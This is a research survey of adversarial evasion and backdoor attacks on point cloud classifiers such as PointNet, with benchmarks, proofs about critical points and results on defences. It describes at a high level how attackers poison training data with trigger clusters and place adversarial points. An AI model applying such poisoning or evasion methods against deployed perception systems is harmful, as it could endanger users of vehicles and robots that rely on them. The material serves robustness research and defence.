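# Adversarial robustness and backdoors in point cloud classifiers such as PointNet

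## Point clouds, PointNet and the two kinds of attack

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and a program can make one from a computer-aided design (CAD) model by scattering points over its faces. A point cloud classifier takes a point cloud and returns a label, such as "chair" or "pedestrian". PointNet, a neural network that a group at Stanford University published in 2016, was the first to classify raw points directly, and many later classifiers build on it.

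Researchers study two kinds of attack on these classifiers. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an object's points at test time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts altered examples in the training data so that the classifier learns to predict a class the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern appears. The way PointNet combines points affects both kinds of attack.

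### Why the order of the points must not matter

The pixels of an image sit on a fixed grid, so a network can use their positions in the file. A point cloud file also lists its points in some order, but that order carries no information. The same n points can be listed in n! orders, and for 1,024 points, a common size in this field, n! has 2,640 digits. A classifier has to give the same answer for all of these orders.

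Before PointNet, most researchers avoided the problem by converting the cloud into a regular format. Some rendered it as a set of images. Others divided space into small cubes. *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) used a grid of 30 × 30 × 30 cells, each marked as inside or outside the object. A grid that coarse blurs fine detail, and a finer one quickly requires much more computation, because the number of cells grows with the cube of the resolution.

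*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of processing points directly on a 40-class object recognition task. An ordinary network that took the points in arbitrary order reached 24.2% accuracy, and sorting the points first raised this only to 45.0%. No ordering of points in space is stable, so a slight shift can send a point to a distant place in the list. A recurrent network, which reads the points as a sequence, reached 78.5%. Symmetric functions, whose value does not depend on the order of their inputs, did best, with averaging reaching 83.8% and taking the maximum reaching 87.1%.

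### How PointNet computes a label

PointNet applies the same small network, h, to every point separately. This network turns the three coordinates of a point x into a vector h(x) of K numbers, with K = 1,024 in the standard design. For each of the K positions, or channels, PointNet then keeps only the largest value that any point in the cloud produced. Engineers call this step max pooling. Its result is the global feature, a single vector of K maxima that stands for the whole object. A second network, γ, reads the global feature and gives one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. For a cloud S, the whole computation is

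f(S) = γ( max over x in S of h(x) ),

with the maximum taken channel by channel.

Suppose there were only two channels and three points, with h values of (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). Taking the maximum in each channel gives a global feature of (0.7, 0.9), whatever the order of the points. The point with values (0.5, 0.4) supplies neither maximum, so deleting it would not change the global feature. The other two are critical points, and PointNet's reputation for robustness comes from the fact that such points alone determine the global feature.

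Qi and colleagues proved that a network of this form, although it keeps only maxima, can approximate any continuous function of a point set as closely as desired if it has enough channels. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks. One predicts a matrix that rotates and stretches the coordinates, and the other predicts a matrix for the intermediate features. Together they raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. Both matrices depend on the whole cloud, so the formula above is exact only for the version without these networks.

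PointNet is also efficient, with 3.5 million parameters and about 440 million arithmetic operations per object. A leading image-based method of the time needed 62 billion operations.

PointNet's main weakness is that h processes each point separately, so the network does not directly capture local shape. PointNet++ (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) picks centres spread evenly over the cloud, groups the points within a ball around each centre and runs a small PointNet on each group. It then repeats this on the smaller set of ball summaries, and reaches 90.7% on the same task from the same 1,024 points.

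*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours. For each link, it computes a feature from the point and its offset to the neighbour, then takes the channel-wise maximum over the point's links. It recomputes the links after every layer by feature similarity, so points on the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours. PointNet is the special case that uses no neighbours.

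### ModelNet40 and KITTI

Most experiments in this field use ModelNet40. Wu and colleagues collected 151,128 CAD models in 660 categories from the web, had crowdworkers and then their own team remove wrong or unrealistic ones, and chose 40 common categories for their tests. Later papers share a version with 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each model and scaled the points to fit a sphere of radius 1, so distances on this dataset are relative to the object's size.

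The point clouds in ModelNet40 have no holes, noise or hidden sides, unlike those from a real sensor, so results on them may not carry over to a car's scanner.

The real scans come from KITTI. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it in 2011 from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, as they describe in *Vision meets Robotics*. The car's rotating laser scanner captured about 120,000 points per scan, and the dataset includes 3D boxes around objects of eight classes, among them cars, pedestrians and cyclists. KITTI is still in use as a benchmark. In September 2026 its maintainers asked entrants, on the KITTI website, to resubmit a month of results after a server failure.

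KITTI's scans show whole streets, so anyone testing a classifier has to cut out the objects first. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) took the points inside each object's bounding box, merged cars, vans and trucks into a "vehicle" class and pedestrians and cyclists into a "human" class, and discarded objects with fewer than 256 points. Balancing the classes left 2,662 clouds. PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN all score between 99.5% and 99.7% on this set, compared with 88.5% to 91.5% on ModelNet40 in the same experiments. Telling vehicles from humans is an easy task, which matters when interpreting attack results on KITTI.

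### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes the classifier's input but not the classifier. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) defined two forms of it. The attacker can shift points, replacing each point xᵢ with xᵢ + δᵢ, or add a set of new points z, turning the cloud x into x ∪ z. Adding points has no counterpart in images, where an attacker can't insert extra pixels. Xiang, Qi and Li did not let the attacker remove points, because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the object's surface. Others did allow removal, and Naderi and Bajić's (2023) survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, treats it as a separate form of attack.

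A targeted attack must make the classifier output one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can use any wrong class. Xiang, Qi and Li define the targeted attack as finding the cloud x′ that minimises the distance D(x, x′) while the classifier assigns x′ to the target class. In practice the attacker minimises the weighted distance plus the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the target class. This gap counts as zero once the target class leads. Because the network is differentiable, the attacker can compute how each coordinate of each point affects this sum and adjust the points step by step.

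A common alternative is to fix a limit on the distance and search for the change within that limit that most increases the classifier's error. Researchers report the adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier gets right under attack, or the attack success rate, the share it misclassifies as the attacker intended. Both figures depend on the size of the change, so they are hard to interpret without it.

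### Measuring the size of a change

When the attacker only shifts points, every altered point has a known original, so the change can be measured with ordinary norms. L2 is the square root of the sum of squared movements, and L∞ is the largest single movement. When the number of points changes, the points no longer match one to one, so researchers compare each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. Hausdorff distance is the largest of these nearest-point distances, and Chamfer distance is their average or sum.

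For example, four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The attacker slides point b along an edge towards a and lifts point c off the square's plane.

| Point | Original position | Position after the attack | Distance moved | New position to nearest original point | Original position to nearest new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
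| b | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L2 size of this change is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, and the L∞ size is 0.8. For the other two measures, Xiang, Qi and Li use only the squared distance from each new point to the nearest original point. Their Hausdorff distance is the largest of these, 0.6² = 0.36, and their Chamfer distance is the average, (0 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0) / 4 = 0.10. Point b moved furthest, but it landed close to a, so it adds only 0.01 to the Chamfer distance and doesn't affect the Hausdorff distance.

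Xiang, Qi and Li had a sound reason for their choice of direction, since they used these measures for added points, which leave the original object in place. But b left a gap at (1, 0, 0), which shows up only when comparing in the opposite direction. In that direction the Hausdorff distance is 0.8² = 0.64. Naderi and Bajić print the formula for this direction but describe the reverse in words. Their Chamfer distance adds both directions without averaging, which gives 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40, fourteen times the figure from Xiang, Qi and Li for the same four points.

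Distances from two papers are comparable only if they were computed with the same direction, squaring and averaging. The one-directional measures are zero for dropped points, however many are removed, because every remaining point is an original point. Attacks that drop points are therefore usually measured by the number removed, which is 100 for Drop100 and 200 for Drop200.

### What the attacker knows

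In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim classifier, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients through it. Most published evasion attacks on point clouds are white-box. This setting is the hardest test for a classifier, but not the most likely in practice, because companies seldom share their models. An attacker without such access may still be able to query the classifier and observe its outputs, which is one form of black-box attack.

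The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute classifier, computing the altered clouds on it and using them against the victim. Transfer attacks work well for images but much less reliably for point clouds. Xiang and colleagues tried one with 32 added points, computed on a substitute PointNet trained on separate data. Across nine pairs of original and target classes, the success rate never exceeded 45.0% against PointNet++ or 40.5% against DGCNN, and for several pairs it was zero.

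An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place, and a serious test of a defence must include one. Many defences delete outliers, meaning points unusually far from their neighbours, before the classifier processes the cloud. If an attacker ignores this step, it may remove the points that would have caused the error. Naderi and Bajić describe an attack called JGBA that accounts for the filter by searching for a change that raises the classifier's error on the altered cloud both before and after outlier removal.

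### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor attacker can work through the training data, without modifying the finished classifier. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure. The attacker takes a small share of the training set, for example 5%, adds a trigger to each of those clouds and changes their labels to the target class t. The trigger can be a small ball of points beside the object, or a slight rotation. The victim then trains on the mixture in the usual way. If the attack works, the classifier assigns almost any cloud with the trigger to t and classifies all other clouds normally. Xiang and colleagues published their own attack within weeks of *PointBA*, and both papers presented theirs as the first backdoor attack on point clouds. Xiang and colleagues restrict the trigger to objects of one source class, for example to make the classifier mistake pedestrians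 for cars.

An evasion attacker has to find a weakness that training happened to leave, usually with a new computation for each input, and needs access to the model or a good substitute for it. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness, and the same change then works on nearly every object of the source class. This attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture or parameters, but does need a way to tamper with the training data. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers who need large datasets gather them from many sources and cannot be sure that all of them are trustworthy. Li and colleagues add the case of a developer who downloads a public dataset or a pretrained model from an untrustworthy source.

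The two attacks also differ in what a defender can inspect. In an evasion attack, the defender at least has the altered input. A backdoor is inactive until the trigger appears, and since accuracy on clean data hardly changes, the usual check on held-out examples will not reveal it. Someone who receives only the trained classifier has neither the poisoned samples nor the trigger to examine.

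## Critical points and what they guarantee

PointNet's max pooling ignores every point that does not set the maximum for any feature. Qi and colleagues formalized this in Theorem 2 of their paper and offered it as the reason for the network's robustness.

### Theorem 2

The theorem covers the basic network f(S) = γ(u(S)), where u(S) is the global feature of the cloud S, with K channels. Every cloud S has a set of critical points C_S and a larger set N_S such that

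f(T) = f(S) whenever C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S,

and C_S has at most K points. In words, the class scores stay exactly the same if a change keeps all the critical points and adds nothing outside N_S. Qi and colleagues call N_S the upper-bound shape.

The proof is short.

1. γ receives only the global feature, so two clouds with the same global feature get the same scores.
2. For each channel, pick one point of S that reaches the maximum. The picked points form C_S. K channels give at most K points, and fewer when one point wins several channels.
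3. Let N_S be the set of all positions x in space where h(x) is no larger than u(S) in any channel. Every point of S belongs to it.
4. Suppose T contains C_S and lies inside N_S. In each channel, the maximum over T can't be lower than before, because the point that reached it is still there. It can't be higher either, because no point in N_S exceeds it. So u(T) = u(S), and therefore f(T) = f(S).

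For example, let h(x) = (x, −x) for points x on a line, and let S = {1, 2, 5}. The three points give (1, −1), (2, −2) and (5, −5), so the global feature is (5, −1). The first maximum comes from point 5 and the second from point 1, so these are the critical points. A position x belongs to N_S if x ≤ 5 and −x ≤ −1, which means 1 ≤ x ≤ 5.

| Change | New cloud | Global feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | {1, 2, 5} | (5, −1) |
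| Delete 2 | {1, 5} | (5, −1) |
| Move 2 to 4 | {1, 4, 5} | (5, −1) |
| Add 3 and 4.5 | {1, 2, 3, 4.5, 5} | (5, −1) |
| Add 6 | {1, 2, 5, 6} | (6, −1) |
| Delete 5 | {1, 2} | (2, −1) |
| Move 1 to 0 | {0, 2, 5} | (5, 0) |

These two channels record only the smallest and largest points in the cloud, so changes between those points do not affect the output. No choice of γ could distinguish {1, 5} from a thousand points spread from 1 to 5. The theorem also holds in only one direction, because the global feature can change without changing the label. For example, γ may assign (5, −1) and (6, −1) to the same class.

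In a trained PointNet, h has 1,024 learned channels, most of which respond to some region of space. Qi and colleagues mapped N_S for real objects by passing positions from a cube with side length 2 through h and keeping those that did not exceed the object's maximum in any channel. In their figures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton.

### How many points are critical

The bound of K critical points is useful only if the cloud has many more than K points. With N points and K channels, at least N − K points are not critical. PointNet's standard setting on ModelNet40 has 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, so the bound does not guarantee any non-critical points.

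The bound is even weaker for the full PointNet. Each of its two alignment networks has its own max pooling layer with 1,024 channels, so a point that is not critical for the global feature can still change the matrices that transform all the other points. The proof still holds if C_S includes the critical points of all three pooling layers, but the limit then rises to 3,072, three times the number of points in the cloud. The theorem does not hold in this form for PointNet++ and DGCNN, because deleting one point changes the features of its neighbours.

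Trained networks have fewer critical points than the bound allows. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) reports 450 to 500 critical points in ModelNet clouds of 2,048 points, about a quarter of each cloud. Those counts come from particular clouds, and others could have more. A smaller K would give a useful guarantee. With 64 channels, at least 960 of 1,024 points could be removed without changing the output. But Qi and colleagues found that going from 64 to 1,024 channels raises accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

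Influence is also very uneven among the points. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all points contribute equally to a prediction and close to 1 when a few contribute nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.91 for PointNet with max pooling and 0.53 with average pooling. This concentration makes the classifier more robust to random deletion, which will probably miss the few important points, but it also helps an attacker who can find them.

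### PointNet's own corruption tests

Qi and colleagues tested the basic PointNet, without alignment networks, on ModelNet40 clouds with missing points. Deleting half the points lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when they had chosen the original 1,024 by furthest point sampling, which spreads points evenly over the surface, and by 3.8 percentage points when they had chosen them at random. They also compared PointNet with VoxNet, which classifies a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of occupied cells. With half the points missing, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points.

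Theorem 2 can't fully explain this result, although Qi and colleagues present it as an explanation. The theorem covers only deletions that leave every critical point in place. If a cloud has several hundred critical points, deleting half the cloud at random removes about half of them, and the chance of removing none is practically zero.

A more likely reason is that neighbouring points on a surface have similar features. When a critical point disappears, the channel's maximum falls only to the second-highest value. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, use the size of this drop to estimate how much each point matters. On a densely sampled surface, the second-highest value often comes from a close neighbour, so the drop is small. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) similarly reports that, away from an object's prominent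 parts, the choice of critical points looks nearly random. Random deletion therefore does little harm as long as some neighbours survive, but cutting away a whole region removes the neighbours too.

Extra points are a harder test. Qi and colleagues inserted outliers scattered uniformly through the sphere around the object. Accuracy stayed above 80% with 20% outliers, but only for networks trained with outliers. The theorem suggests why this training matters. Some channels respond to regions where the object has no points, so their maxima are low. A single stray point there can raise them, which places it outside N_S. Nothing in the architecture prevents this, so the network has to learn to give stray points low values.

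### Small movements of many points

The theorem gives no guarantee when critical points move. For that case, Qi and colleagues appeal to the continuity of h, which ensures that a small enough movement of a point changes its features only slightly but sets no bound on how small the movement must be. For example, h(x) = 1000x is continuous, but a shift of 0.01 in x changes its value by 10.

A usable guarantee against point movement needs two numbers, L and m, that Theorem 2 does not supply. If no channel of h changes by more than L per unit of distance and no point moves further than r, then no channel's maximum changes by more than L × r. If γ also keeps the same label as long as no channel of the global feature changes by more than m, then the label is safe for all movements up to r = m/L. For a cloud close to the boundary between two classes, m may be almost zero.

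Finding a safe distance for a trained network takes a separate computation, and *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) describes one. It starts from the range of positions each point may take and calculates bounds on every later value in the network. Max pooling is difficult to bound because it combines thousands of values at once. An earlier method, DeepPoly, uses the highest value any input could reach as a constant upper bound on the maximum. If x₁ lies between −1 and −0.1 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the maximum of the two always equals x₂, but DeepPoly's upper bound is 1 even when x₂ is 0.2. The 2021 method takes maxima over groups of up to ten values and then combines the groups, which makes tighter bounds practical to compute.

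### Random corruption and deliberate change

Random damage and an attack can be the same size and have very different effects. With 98 points between 1 and 5, the example on the line has 100 points in total. Deleting one point at random changes the global feature 2% of the time, but an attacker who knows h can change it every time by deleting the point at 5.

A white-box attacker can identify the exact critical points of any cloud, then move or delete them, or add a point outside N_S. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that attacks on critical points succeed against PointNet. A backdoor attacker can also exploit critical points, since the points of an inserted trigger can become critical.

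Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, leave attacks out of their benchmark because of this difference. In their view, attacks measure a classifier's worst case and can't show how it handles damage from sensors and processing. For the same reason, a good score on random corruption is no evidence of safety against an attacker.

Training against attacks does not fully protect classifiers from random damage either. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, trained classifiers on clouds whose points an attack had shifted. DGCNN's average error on five kinds of noise fell from 25.7% to 13.8%, but its error on five kinds of missing or uneven points barely changed, from 37.4% to 36.8%. PointNet's average error over all corruptions fell only from 28.3% to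 25.9%, while mixing points from two objects in each training example lowered it to 21.8%.

### Corruption benchmarks

Until 2022, researchers chose their own corruptions to test, most often randomly deleting points or shifting them slightly. PointNet does well on both. Two benchmarks published in 2022 cover a wider range of corruptions, and both apply them to the ModelNet40 test set at five levels of severity.

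ModelNet-C, from Ren and colleagues, tests classifiers on seven corruptions that may not be used in training. For each corruption, the classifier's total error over the five severity levels is divided by DGCNN's, and the average of the seven ratios is the mean corruption error (mCE). A score of 1 means as many errors as DGCNN, and lower is better. PointNet scores 0.500 on random deletion and 0.642 on random shifts, and is among the best architectures on both. But it scores 2.980, about three times DGCNN's error, when random points are added inside the unit sphere. Its overall mCE of 1.422 was the worst of the ten architectures.

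ModelNet40-C, from Sun and colleagues, has fifteen corruptions and uses plain error rates, some of which the table gives in per cent. The last column shows one of the best results of 2026, from *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026), which adapts Uni3D, a large network pretrained on 3D data.

| Corruption | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Uni3D, adapted (2026) |
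|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clusters of points removed | 12.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Gaussian noise on every point | 14.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Random background points added | 93.6 | 18.6 | 53.1 | 8.0 |
| Rotation by up to 15° | 36.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| One side hidden (occlusion) | 52.3 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 40.1 |
| Simulated laser scan | 54.9 | 66.5 | 81.0 | 42.6 |
| Average of all fifteen | 28.3 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 12.6 |

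PointNet's error on undamaged clouds is 9.3%, so losing small clusters of points increases it only slightly. Background points make PointNet fail almost completely, as the reasoning about N_S suggests for a model trained without outliers. PointNet++ is much more accurate on these clouds because it groups only points within a fixed radius, which leaves distant outliers out of most groups. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours however far away they are, so it can link an object's points to outliers.

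Occlusion and laser scanning remove whole sides of an object, including the nearby points that could have replaced lost critical points. PointNet's error rate exceeded 50% on both, although no other architecture in the 2022 tests did better on the simulated laser scans.

### Pooling designed against outliers

A maximum is sensitive to outliers because one extreme value can change it. Adding the value 100 to the set {1, 2, 5} moves the maximum from 5 to 100 and the mean from 2.7 to 27, but moves the median only from 2 to 3.5. Several researchers have therefore replaced PointNet's max pooling with functions less sensitive to a few extreme values.

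In *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*, Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021) pool each channel by finding the value around which most points cluster. Their histogram pooling divides the values between −10 and 10 into 70 intervals and outputs the position of the fullest one. A second version, based on the RANSAC fitting method, tries many candidate values and keeps the one with the most other values nearby. They compared both with truncated quadratic pooling, an existing method that limits the influence of distant values.

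These methods somewhat reduce accuracy on clean data. PointNet without alignment networks reached 87% on ModelNet40 with max pooling and 84% with histogram or truncated quadratic pooling. With uniformly scattered outliers equal to 50% of the object's points, accuracy was about 70% with histogram pooling, about 60% with RANSAC pooling and 40% with truncated quadratic pooling. None of the networks had seen outliers in training. Histogram pooling was also as fast as max pooling, processing the test set in three seconds, while the other two methods took minutes.

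Clustered outliers are more difficult to handle. Mukhaimar and colleagues added two flat background surfaces near each ModelNet40 object. With 200 points on these surfaces, accuracy fell from 87% to 61% for max pooling and from 83% to 78% for histogram pooling. With 400 points, it fell to 57% and 66%. On ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor scans, histogram pooling lost its advantage when the test clouds included all the recorded background. Max pooling scored 73%, histogram pooling 70% and truncated quadratic pooling 58%. Max pooling was also the most robust to random deletion until more than 70% of the points were gone.

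Mukhaimar and colleagues say their method works as long as the outliers do not form a sharper peak than the object's own points. Random outliers rarely do. An attacker who can choose where to put the points may be able to create such a peak, so these results do not show how well robust pooling would withstand an attack.

Researchers disagree about whether replacing max pooling with mean or median pooling protects against outliers. Mukhaimar and colleagues found that neither removes the effect of outliers in PointNet. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) reports that, in a network with a different per-point function, mean and median pooling stayed accurate under noise or background outliers, while max pooling failed badly. The per-point function probably explains much of the difference. In the same paper, switching from max to mean pooling cut that network's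 error on corrupted clouds from 47.7% to 37.7%, but raised the error of PCT, a standard transformer, from 51.9% to 52.7%. Changing the pooling function therefore helps only if the features it combines are suitable.

### Corruption robustness in 2026

Scores on the synthetic benchmarks have improved a great deal. The best mCE on ModelNet-C in 2022 was 0.571, which Ren and colleagues obtained by training the GDANet network with WOLFMix, a method that deforms training objects and mixes them in pairs. Li, Ma and Yin reported 0.465 in July 2026, also with WOLFMix.

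Their method counts how many channels each point wins in the pooling layer and discards the points that win the most, because in a damaged cloud these are often outliers. The more evenly the wins are spread, the fewer points it keeps. If 512 of 1,024 points shared the wins equally, it would keep only 102 points, none of them critical in the original cloud. On ULIP-2, another large pretrained network, this step alone cut the average error on ModelNet40-C from 24.1% to 17.6%. The classifier can evidently recognise many objects without the points that, by Theorem 2, are enough to fix its output. This is further evidence that surfaces contain many near-substitutes for each critical point.

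Missing regions remain the main weakness. Even the best adapted network in the table misclassifies about 40% of occluded clouds. *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a network that classifies 89.5% of ModelNet40 objects correctly from only 128 points but reaches 60.7% accuracy in the paper's strongest occlusion test.

Training on one kind of damage also does little for other kinds. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) trained ten architectures to produce similar features for a cloud and its rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies. They used ten of the ModelNet40 classes, so their figures are not comparable with those above. PointNet's average accuracy on ModelNet40-C rose from 66.3% to 76.6%, while DGCNN's fell from 80.6% to 78.8%, and the two best models tied at 82.3%. Accuracy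 improved only on the types of corruption that resembled the training copies.

Li, Ma and Yin got less encouraging results on real scans, when they tested four pretrained networks on a corrupted version of ScanObjectNN. Without WOLFMix, their method lowered the mCE of two networks by about 0.1 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised that of the other two by 0.04 and 0.12. Adding WOLFMix, which had helped on both synthetic benchmarks, made all four networks worse.

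## How far PointNet resists adversarial perturbation

PointNet is relatively robust to random damage, such as deleted points, and to many attacks computed on a different network. White-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters, have fooled it on almost every object since 2018. Researchers often call PointNet relatively robust, but whether that is accurate also depends on the network it is compared with.

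### White-box attacks with shifted and added points

Xiang, Qi and Li attacked PointNet because of its reputation for robustness. They trained it on ModelNet40 and took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes, such as airplane, bottle and sofa. For each object, they tried to make PointNet predict each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 targeted attacks.

The search penalizes the size of the change with a weight λ. If λ is too small, the change becomes obvious, and if it is too large, the label stays the same. Xiang, Qi and Li tried up to ten values of λ per attack, narrowing the range each time, and kept the smallest change that worked.

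Attacks that shifted existing points succeeded against PointNet every time. On objects of radius 1, about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved less than 0.03.

Adding points is a harder search, because a new point can go anywhere in space. Xiang, Qi and Li started each new point on top of a critical point, let the search move it, and discarded points that barely moved, since these do not change the shape. This attack also succeeded every time, adding 51 points on average when the search penalised the Chamfer distance and 88 when it penalised the Hausdorff distance. But some points in the Chamfer version lay as far as 0.42 from the object, compared with 0.18 in the Hausdorff version.

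In the third kind of attack, the new points had to form one to three compact clusters of 32 points each. To choose where the search would start, Xiang, Qi and Li took the 32 most important critical points from each of eight objects of the target class, grouped these 256 points by location and used the largest groups. The search also minimised each cluster's diameter and its distance from the object. A variant replaced the clusters with small aeroplanes of 64 points, whose shape the search could alter only slightly.

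| Attack | Success, all class pairs | Success, hardest class pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 100% | 100% |
| Adding scattered points | 100% | 100% |
| Three clusters | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| Two clusters | 98.2% | 64.0% |
| One cluster | 78.8% | 4.0% |
| Three aeroplanes | 97.3% | 56.0% |
| Two aeroplanes | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| One aeroplane | 54.6% | 8.0% |

Each class pair has 25 objects, so 4.0% means that one cluster fooled PointNet on a single object of the hardest pair.

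### Why one compact cluster is harder

Max pooling accounts for much of the gap between one cluster and many scattered points. When an attacker adds a set of points Z to a cloud S, the global feature becomes

u(S ∪ Z) = max( u(S), max over z in Z of h(z) ),

channel by channel. If all 32 points of a cluster sat at the same position z, the inner maximum would equal h(z), and the cluster would have exactly the same effect as one added point. The attacker would control only three numbers, the coordinates of z. A real cluster has some width, but the more compact it is, the closer it comes to this case. By the same count, three clusters give the attacker about nine numbers, 51 scattered points give 153, and shifting all 1,024 points gives 3,072.

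In the earlier example on a line, h(x) = (x, −x) and S = {1, 2, 5}, so the global feature is (5, −1). Suppose the target class requires at least 6 in the first channel and at least 0 in the second. A single added point would need both x ≥ 6 and x ≤ 0, which is impossible, but adding two points, at 6 and 0, meets both requirements.

Adding points also cannot lower any max-pooled feature. The object's own critical points stay in place, so the attacker has to outweigh the evidence for the true class without removing any of it.

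Xiang, Qi and Li also note that the search is difficult because gradient steps tend to leave a cluster near its starting position. Even the 78.8% overstates what a compact cluster can do, because the average single cluster was 0.54 in diameter, more than a quarter of the width of the sphere that holds the object. With three clusters, the average diameter fell to 0.18.

The same difficulty affects defenders who search a classifier for a backdoor, because the trigger they look for is often one small cluster.

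### Stronger and weaker attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues added up to 100 points per cloud, starting from random positions, and PointNet still classified 75.1% of objects correctly, compared with 89.2% without an attack. On its own, this result could mean that PointNet resists added points well or that the attack was weak.

*Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) compares an older attack with a new one under identical limits. The new attack places the added points where the gradient is largest and moves them in large steps at first, so they can travel across the whole surface. It then shortens the steps over 500 rounds and pulls back any point that strays too far from the object. With 100 added points, all within 0.1 of an original point, the older attack fooled PointNet on 36.9% of objects and the new one on 99.5%.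 With 25 points, the rates were 8.5% and 88.5%.

PointNet is also more vulnerable to attacks that take more gradient steps. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019), an attack with one step fooled it on 58.8% of ModelNet40 objects, and one with ten steps fooled it on 90.1%.

Comparisons between point networks also depend on the choice of attack. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (2019) tests six white-box attacks on undefended classifiers. Three move points slightly, and three deform the object's shape.

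| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps within an L2 limit | 99.1% | 100.0% | 42.0% |
| Search with a penalty on Chamfer distance | 100.0% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Points moved along or very near the surface | 89.8% | 98.8% | 34.5% |
| Surface deformed and points spread out again | 97.5% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| Thin sticks added to the surface | 93.8% | 85.4% | 83.2% |
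| Neighbouring points pulled towards a few moving centres | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

DGCNN looks robust in the first and third rows and very vulnerable in the second and last. The results differ partly because the second attack adjusts its penalty weight for each object, while the first has a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DGCNN's changing links may also break up the gradients that an attack follows. A classifier of that kind can withstand simple gradient attacks but still fail against a better search.

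### Comparison with image and voxel networks

The claim that PointNet is more robust than other networks rests partly on tests with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Xiang, Qi and Li converted each image to black and white and sampled 256 points from the digit for PointNet. They then attacked LeNet, a small image network, with a single gradient step that changed each pixel by ε on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested three classifiers on the altered images.

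| Change per pixel (ε) | LeNet | LeNet on black-and-white images | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 70.7% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 35.5% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

At the largest perturbation, PointNet kept 63.8% accuracy, compared with 9.0% for LeNet. But the attack used LeNet's gradients, so it was a white-box attack on LeNet and only a transfer attack on PointNet. The middle column also shows that converting the images to black and white removes much of the attack before classification. At ε = 0.4, this step alone raised LeNet's accuracy from 12.0% to 75.4%, closing about three quarters of the gap between LeNet and PointNet.

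Zhang and colleagues also used MNIST, attacking an image network and a PointNet that each classified about 99% of clean digits correctly. Attacks on the image network that cut its accuracy to 0% left PointNet's at 98.9% or higher. PointNet lost this advantage when they attacked it directly using its own gradients, which cut its accuracy to 21%. The same altered digits cut the image network's accuracy to 60.8%, but the digits no longer looked natural after conversion to images, so this figure is weak evidence about realistic attacks.

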